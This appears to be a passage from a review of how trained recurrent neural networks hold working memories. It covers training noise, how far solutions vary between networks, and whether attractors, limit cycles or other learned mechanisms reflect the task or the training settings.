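When the go signal came 1.2 seconds late or never came, only networks trained with internal noise kept a stable choice. This suggests that noise during training can favour a memory that outlasts the trained delay, but it does not show whether the memory lay at a fixed point or on a slow-point manifold. The recorded target also guided the output throughout the normal delay, so noise was not the only reason for the networks to hold the choice steady.

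### Networks that train better with noise

Noise during training can also affect whether a network learns a task. In *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics important for robust working memory*, Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained networks to judge whether two stimuli had the same sign. Each network had 200 units with a sigmoid response, 80% of them excitatory and 20% inhibitory. Training could adjust each unit's time constant between 20 and 125 ms.

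The researchers added up to ten random noise signals, each of which reached many units at once. In the 2023 preprint, 33 of 50 networks learned to bridge a 250 ms delay within the limit of 20,000 trials without noise, and all 50 did with ten noise signals. The successful networks took about as many trials to learn with noise as without it, although the published abstract describes noise as speeding up training.

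Networks trained with the random signals also performed better with noise in later tests and with delays longer than 250 ms. Their time constants were longer, especially in inhibitory units. The units most involved in the slowest patterns of activity also fired more strongly during the delay.

Slow units can help by holding activity longer without feedback and by averaging out rapid fluctuations. After 250 ms without feedback, a unit with a 125 ms time constant keeps about 14% of its activity, while a unit with a 20 ms time constant keeps almost none. Under the preprint's update rule, the added signals make the 125 ms unit fluctuate less than 40% as much as the 20 ms unit.

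Neither effect fully explains the results. When Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues set the time constants to 125 ms in a network trained without the random signals, its performance fell. In two tasks without a delay, the signals did not slow the inhibitory units, and they made training take longer. The researchers say they do not know why the change in the memory task mainly affected inhibitory units.

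According to the preprint's equations, every unit in every network, including the comparison networks, received its own random input with a variance of 0.01. The researchers call this sensory noise, but it entered the units directly and so acted as internal noise. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding shared noise to networks that were already noisy. Training could also adjust the weights that carried the shared noise, so a network could learn to reduce that noise's effect on the memory.

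The results also do not show that noise replaced changing activity with attractors. The researchers examined one network trained with the shared noise and one trained without it, treating the average activity during the delay as a fixed point. Small disturbances died away in both networks, but more slowly in the one trained with shared noise, which puts it closer to the boundary where disturbances would grow.

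### Testing a network without its training noise

Where noise enters a unit's calculation during training can change how the network behaves when the noise stops. Noise can enter inside the activation function f, as part of the unit's total input, or outside f, added to the unit's activity. *Paradoxical Noise Preference in RNNs* (2026) reports that networks trained with noise inside f often perform best with about as much noise as they had in training, while networks trained with noise outside f perform best with none.

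A likely reason is that f is curved. If a rectified-linear unit has an average input of 0, its activity is 0 without noise. Noise of typical size 0.05 inside f raises its average activity to about 0.02, because the unit passes on the positive fluctuations and blocks the negative ones. Training can adjust the other weights to this extra activity, which disappears when the noise is turned off.

Researchers usually search for attractors in the network's equations with the noise removed, so the fixed points they find could differ from the states around which the network holds its memory on noisy trials. Comparing those fixed points with the average activity on noisy trials would reveal such a difference.

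## Whether a learned mechanism is a property of the task

The timing of the loss, the learning rate and the penalties all changed what some networks learned, even though the correct answers stayed the same. This complicates a common use of trained networks, which is to work out how a brain might perform a task. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Networks trained on task T show mechanism M.
2. Training finds what T requires.
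3. So T requires M.
4. A brain or another network that performs T therefore probably uses M.

The claim that a task T requires a mechanism M can mean that nothing can perform T without M, that M is the best way to perform T under certain limits, such as a limit on energy, or only that training usually produces M. A single network that performs T without M shows that M is not necessary, but only a better solution under the same limits can show that M is not the best. A researcher has to train many networks to find out how often training produces M, and the answer depends on the networks' settings.

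Examining only one network can mislead a researcher about whether its mechanism is a property of the task. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained networks with identical settings on several tasks and found qualitatively different solutions. The networks produced the same outputs during training, so performance alone could not reveal the difference. They argued that researchers should chart the solutions training produces before using any as a model of a brain circuit.

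### The same fixed points in different architectures

One position is that the task determines at least part of the mechanism a network learns. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this on three tasks: the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak had used, producing a sine wave at a frequency set by the input, and summing one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

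The experiments combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. Training each of the 96 configurations with 30 random seeds gave 2,880 networks per task. One architecture was the standard recurrent network, and the other three had gates, which are learned controls over how much of its old state each unit keeps.

They compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align one network's activity with another's. They compared the dynamics by searching for fixed points and working out how these were connected. In the memory task, for example, they started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to.

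The geometry differed systematically across architectures and activation functions, but the arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, networks of all architectures developed the eight stable fixed points and the saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found. In the adding task, all of them developed approximate line attractors. The standard networks stored the running total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1.

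Maheswaranathan and colleagues reasoned that if a property recurs across very different networks, the task probably determines it, so brain circuits that perform the task should have it too. The geometry of activity would be a poor guide to such properties, because in the adding task, trained and untrained rectified-linear networks had more similar geometry than trained networks with different activation functions did.

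The study is strong evidence that architecture matters less than one might expect, but it tested a limited set of training choices. All three tasks had target outputs throughout the trial. In the memory task, the pulses arrived at random times, so a network had to hold each output for an unpredictable period, which favours fixed points for the reasons given earlier. The study did not test whether the same structure would appear if errors counted only at the end of the trial.

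It also used only the learning rate that worked best for each configuration, so it could not show whether other workable rates would lead to other mechanisms. In the memory task, the comparison excluded networks that did not have the most common number of fixed points. Fewer than 10% of the networks were excluded, but a network that learned a different mechanism would probably have been among them.

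### How far solutions spread

Networks can agree to varying degrees, closely in one respect and little in another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured solution degeneracy, which is how much the internal solutions vary among networks that perform a task equally well. For the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, they trained 3,400 networks on four tasks.

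Two of the tasks were a memory task like the one above and the sine-wave task. The other two were delayed discrimination, in which the network received two pulses separated by a variable delay and indicated which was larger, and path integration, in which it tracked position from speed and direction. Most networks had 128 tanh units. For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped each one shortly after its loss fell below a fixed threshold.

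They measured the spread at three levels:

- **Behaviour.** They doubled the delay in the discrimination task, or the whole trial in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the networks' losses.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next activity from recent activity. They rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible, measured the remaining difference, and averaged it over all pairs of networks.
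- **Weights.** They relabelled the units of one network to make its weights match another's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference.

Networks always differ a little on the dynamics measure because the fitted rules are imperfect. To estimate this error, Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network into two halves and measured the distance between them. The distances between different networks were about ten times as large on average, so most of the measured spread reflected real differences between networks.

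They then changed four factors:

| Change | Spread in behaviour | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Stronger feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty for sparse or low-rank weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The tasks became more complex mainly through added channels. The memory task, for instance, went from 3 bits to 32. In the discrimination task, lengthening the delay had the same effect as adding channels, as did adding a second output that reported the size of the difference between the pulses. These results fit Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions.

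The weights nevertheless differed more between networks as the tasks became harder, so networks with similar dynamics need not have similar weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks force training to move the weights further from their random starting points, and they found larger weight changes on these tasks.

Some of the variation in weights between networks doesn't affect what they do. In a tanh network, the output stays the same if a unit's activity and offset change sign along with all its connections to the input, the readout and other units. Relabelling the units cannot undo this change, so the measure counts the original and altered networks as different.

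Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's activity patterns. When it is weak, the network keeps most of its initial random patterns and its weights change only slightly, so different random starts lead to different dynamics. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials less alike. The researchers think these networks may have overfitted to the trials used in training. Networks that look alike during a normal trial can therefore behave differently when the trial runs longer.

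Larger networks normally do less feature learning, so the researchers kept its strength constant when they tested the effect of size. Without this control, the dynamics might become less alike as networks grow.

The penalties made solutions more alike at every level. One pushed many weights towards zero, and the other favoured weight matrices with few strong patterns. Since the task stayed the same, agreement between networks can come from the penalty as well as the task. This weakens the second step of the reasoning, because if 50 networks agree only when they share a strong penalty, their agreement is evidence about the task and penalty together.

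The average distance between networks also does not show how many use each mechanism. Suppose 45 of 50 networks use one mechanism and 5 use another, and the distance between two networks is 1 if their mechanisms differ and 0 if they match. Of the 1,225 pairs, 225 combine networks with different mechanisms, so the average distance is about 0.18. The average would be the same if all 50 networks used variants of one mechanism, each about 0.18 from every other. Huang and colleagues recommend studying tasks with several distinct solutions to see whether particular factors favour one of them.

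### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Even if every trained network shows M, they may all share a bias against other solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for solutions outside the usual range on three tasks: adding up one of two noisy inputs, the three-bit memory task, and remembering an angle across a variable delay.

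For each task, they first trained 40 standard networks, ten at each of four sizes of initial weights. All the networks trained on the adding task formed line attractors, and those trained on the angle task formed ring attractors.

The researchers then trained a new network with an extra penalty, equal to the share of a standard network's activity that a linear transformation of the new network's activity could reproduce. The penalty left out activity that reached the output, since both networks had to produce the same answers. They then trained a third network to differ from both.

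The direction of this comparison matters because a new network could copy the standard solution in half of its units and fill the other half with large, irrelevant fluctuations. The standard network's activity would then predict little of the new network's, even though the new network contained the whole standard solution. Penalising how well the new network's activity predicts the standard network's closes this loophole.

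The resulting networks did not store memories at stable fixed points or on slow-point manifolds. In the angle task, the ring of fixed points disappeared. Activity rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it. In the memory task, one alternative network had no fixed points that stabilised the eight outputs. Another had unstable fixed points near all eight.

These networks show that all three tasks can be performed, at least approximately, without the usual attractors. But the standard networks usually performed better under the trained conditions, and the alternative networks' outputs in the memory task had slight but visible errors. In the angle task, one alternative did better than the standard networks when both noise and the share of time spent remembering were high, but worse when that share was low. The other alternative never did better than them.

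The alternatives are also a very small sample, so these performance differences may not be typical of rotating solutions. But one working counterexample is still enough to show that the usual mechanism is unnecessary. Qian and Pehlevan also cite work by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. The fourth step can therefore fail even when trained networks reach similar solutions, because the brain may use a solution that this kind of training rarely finds.

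### The best solution under stated limits

A defender of the original reasoning could reply that the extra penalty changed the problem. On this view, a mechanism is a response to the task together with limits on energy, noise and wiring, so changing the limits should change the mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan's later study of penalties and noise supports this view, since they could replace fixed points with changing activity by altering the balance between the penalties on weights and activity. Stroud and colleagues likewise showed that the best way to load a stimulus depends on when the network has to use the memory and on how large the starting activity can be.

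The conclusion in the third step then becomes "T, under limits C, favours M". This is more precise, but the researcher has to show that M comes close to the best possible solution under C. To apply the result to a brain, the researcher also needs independent evidence that the brain operates under similar limits. Otherwise the researcher could try many penalty strengths, keep the one whose networks resemble the recordings, and call the result optimal.

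Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, express the joint effect of task and limits as an equation. They analyse gradient descent with random noise added to each update and a pull that shrinks the weights. After enough training, the probability of finding the network with weights θ is

P(θ) ∝ exp(−total loss / K) × exp(−½ Σ θ²/G)

K sets the amount of noise in training, and G sets the typical squared size of each weight before the network sees any data. Only the first factor depends on the task, and it is the same for two mechanisms with the same loss. Which mechanism appears more often then depends on how large its weights must be and how many different sets of weights produce it.

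A recurrent network can also develop structure that the loss does not require. A recurrent network run for several steps is like a deep feedforward network with one layer per step, except that it uses the same weights at every step. Bauer and colleagues compared the two when the loss measured errors only at the final step. With a weak learning signal, activity patterns at different steps were unrelated in both networks. Above a critical signal strength, the recurrent network's patterns became aligned across time, and its weight matrix gained one unusually large eigenvalue. The feedforward network showed neither change.

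The recurrent and feedforward networks had the same task and loss, so the alignment came from reusing the weights. In a second comparison, the loss covered only some steps. At the other steps, the recurrent network produced values that fitted the surrounding ones, while the feedforward network's output fell back towards the average. Activity in a period without a target can therefore reflect the architecture.

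The theory is exact only for very large networks, and the researchers demonstrated the sudden change with linear units. Aligned activity is also not the same as an attractor. Stroud and colleagues' networks reused their weights too, but their activity became largely sequential when only errors after the go signal counted in training.

The optimality position has most difficulty explaining the effects of training settings that are not part of the objective. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could replace a slow-point manifold with a limit cycle, and that a short silent period after the response favoured limit cycles. The silent period can be treated as part of the problem because it changes what counts as an error, but the learning rate cannot, since a given network has the same loss whatever rate produced it. A defender could reasonably add that a brain must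 also be able to learn its solution, but the learning process then becomes one of the constraints, and researchers would have to measure it in the brain as well.

### One memory task, two codes

The third position is that mechanisms often depend on settings unrelated to the task. *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* (Pals, Macke and Barak, 2024) describes a clear case. Each network received a steady rhythm as a reference and then a brief stimulus, a or b. It had to produce an oscillation that was in step with the reference after a and exactly out of step after b, so it had to remember which stimulus had appeared for the rest of the trial.

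The networks found one of two solutions, depending on the training set-up and the initial weights:

| | Phase code | Rate code |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between a and b | When each unit peaks relative to the reference | Each unit's average activity |
| How the output arises | The network's own oscillation locks to the reference in one of two ways | Some units saturate, and the rest either pass on the reference or reverse it |
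| Paths of the activity | Two linked loops | Two separate loops |

Pals and colleagues checked whether the phase code's loops were attractors. They recorded the network's state once per cycle of the reference, so a repeating loop would appear as a fixed point. Activity from 16 starting states settled onto one of the two loops within 13 cycles, and they confirmed by calculation that small disturbances died away, so each loop was a limit cycle.

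The researchers analysed the phase code in most detail because it matched the brain recordings they wanted to explain. This is a sound way to find out how a phase code could work, but it cannot show that the task requires one, because training on the same task also produced the rate code. Their analysis also yielded the testable prediction that a phase code can hold the memory with a slow reference rhythm only if that rhythm is also weak.

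*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) points out that earlier studies of phase codes often used architectures or penalties that favoured oscillation. To avoid this, the study used a task with no rhythm. The network received three pulses, each standing for 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether their sum was divisible by 3. Only the last three of the trial's 50 steps counted toward the task loss.

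The study covered 90 networks, with five seeds for each combination of two activation functions, three time constants and three noise levels. Some networks used a phase code, in which each pulse moved the activity a fixed distance around a loop. In others, the activity moved between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. One type oscillated rapidly and ended in nine groups of states instead of three. The study concludes that researchers should treat such solutions as "contingent outcomes of optimization".

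The study does not explain why this task has so many solutions when the three-bit memory task seems to have only one. A likely reason is that the memory task has a target at every step, while this task has none for the first 47 steps. The number of pulses may matter too. A line of fixed points can keep track of three numbers, but with 30 the activity could reach the end of the line, which can't happen on a loop. Longer trials might therefore allow fewer solutions.

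Two networks can also perform the same final task with different dynamics because their earlier training differed. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* compared networks trained with and without shaping, a preparatory stage of training before the full task. The researchers found fixed points in both groups, but limit cycles were prominent only in the networks trained with shaping. In the shaped networks, activity settled into a loop when the cue was off, and a fixed point pulled it out of the loop when the cue came on.

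Some features of a solution can be arbitrary while others are not, so whether a mechanism is contingent has to be judged separately for each feature. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In all 20, the slowest rhythm relied on its own distinct group of units, but how the other three rhythms shared units varied from network to network. In Orhan and Ma's sweep, the task accounted for only 20% of the variation in how sequential the activity was.

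### Networks that match until they learn

Anyone making a claim about mechanism also has to specify whether it concerns activity or connections. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, show that two networks can have the same activity and output but different connections, and that the difference can become visible when the networks learn something new.

For example, suppose two networks each have two units, no recurrent connections and one input, which reaches only the first unit, with weight 1. Network A reads out only the first unit and network B reads out both, with every readout weight equal to 1. The second unit is silent in both networks, so their activity and output are identical for every input.

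If training then requires a larger output, gradient descent in network A can only strengthen the first unit's input and readout weights. In network B, it also gives the second unit input, because that unit already has a path to the output. For the same small learning rate, B's output initially changes 1.5 times as fast as A's. A recording made before this training would not have revealed the difference.

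Ger and Barak work this out for networks whose recurrent weights have rank one. With linear units, four numbers determine the activity and output. Each measures how closely two sets of weights align, such as the input weights and the readout weights. Six other numbers don't affect the output but do affect how the network learns. They built two networks that shared the first four numbers and differed in the other six. Adding noise to the input did not distinguish the networks, but training did, because only one network's loss stalled on a plateau.

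The six hidden numbers can also carry traces of earlier training. The researchers trained a linear network on one task, then another, then the first again. With plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values. When they added noise to the training targets, the hidden numbers drifted while performance stayed almost the same. In nonlinear networks, traces of earlier training appeared more easily.

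This limits the fourth step of the reasoning, because matching activity in a brain and a trained network does not show that their connections are alike. It also suggests giving both the same new task and comparing how they learn it. But the theory so far covers only simple networks, and an animal's learning depends on much besides the connections in one circuit.

### What a sound claim needs

A sweep over settings should vary the choices most likely to affect the mechanism. For a memory task, these include the delay schedule, the period in which errors count, the learning rate, the initial weights, the penalties, the noise, the type of unit and the point at which training stops. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because eight choices with three values each give 6,561 combinations, or more than 300,000 networks at 50 seeds each. Changing one choice at a time from a standard setting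 needs only 17 settings, or 850 networks.

The design that needs less compute can miss combinations of settings that matter. In Orhan and Ma's sweep, the weight penalty had little effect until they also changed the type of unit. Adding some random combinations would help catch such cases.

Researchers should report the share of networks that show a given mechanism separately for each training setting. If every network shows it at a low learning rate and none does at a high one, an overall figure of 50% reflects only how many networks they trained at each rate. They should also count networks that failed to learn and those that fit no category, because leaving them out can make the mechanism look more common than it is.

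The number of seeds limits how strong the claim can be. If all the networks at one setting show M, the share of exceptions could still be as high as the following, with 95% confidence:

| Networks trained, all showing M | Highest plausible share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

These limits apply only to new seeds at the same setting, including the same learning rate and loss. They also don't show that M is necessary, since ordinary training may never reach solutions without M. A search that penalises similarity to M, like the one in the 2025 study by Qian and Pehlevan, tests necessity more directly.

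Researchers can probe a network outside its trained trial by running it for longer, disturbing its activity, adding noise or changing the delay. Ghazizadeh and Ching could separate direct from indirect fixed-point networks only by letting them run past the end of the delay. On longer trials, researchers should look at the kind of errors a network makes as well as the loss, because two networks can make equally large errors in opposite directions.

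Showing that M fits the activity is weak evidence for M if other mechanisms fit it too. A claim for M should therefore include a prediction that differs from those of the other mechanisms. If the claim is about a brain, an experimenter should be able to measure the predicted difference there.

### "This task is solved by a line attractor"

This claim is natural for the delayed discrimination task, because the network has to hold a graded value for a variable time, and a line attractor is the obvious candidate for doing so. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the pulses had strengths between 2 and 10, and the delay lasted 5 to 20 steps.

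Saying that a task is "solved by" a line attractor could mean that the task can only be solved this way, or that networks usually learn this solution. Existing evidence counts against the first claim, because Ichikawa and Kaneko found no continuous attractor in networks that performed a similar comparison using oscillations of different sizes. The second, weaker claim could still be true.

The learned mechanism can also depend on the exact output required. Huang and colleagues found that networks developed additional line attractors when they also had to output how much the pulses differed in strength. A result from that version of the task may not apply to a network that outputs only which pulse was stronger.

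The researcher then has to confirm that the trained networks have line attractors. A search should find a row of fixed points close to the activity during the delay, ordered by the strength of the first pulse. At each point, one eigenvalue should be very close to 1 and the rest clearly below it. A network with an eigenvalue of 0.99 instead may perform well at the trained delays, but it would lose most of the difference between stored values within 200 steps.

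The next step is to test other training settings. Suppose 48 of 50 networks show a line attractor when the delay varies and errors count throughout the trial, but only 15 of 50 do when the delay is fixed and errors count only at the response. The original claim would be too broad, but the results would support a narrower one: networks with the experiment's unit type and training method usually learn a line attractor when trained with variable delays and a loss throughout the trial.

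To separate the line attractor from its rivals, the researcher can withhold the second pulse and keep the network running, or give the activity a small push early or late in the delay. The mechanisms should respond differently:

| Mechanism | State after 200 steps without a second pulse | Effect of a small push on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | Values remain in order and equally far apart | A push along the line has the same effect early or late |
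| Slow-point manifold that decays | Values move closer together | An early push has less effect than a late one |
| Several discrete fixed points | Values gather in a few groups | An early push usually disappears |
| Chain of fewer than 200 units | No trace of the first pulse remains | The effect depends on which unit receives the push and when |
| Rotating activity | Values keep moving or fade | The same push can raise or lower the stored value, depending on its timing |

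The push test is more useful for a brain, because an animal may stop doing the task if the delay becomes ten times as long. If pushes along the same direction shift the animal's judgement by the same amount whenever they occur, that favours a line attractor over the other mechanisms in the table. But the experimenter would first have to find the right direction, and Qian and colleagues found that recordings from only a few neurons can suggest a wrong one.
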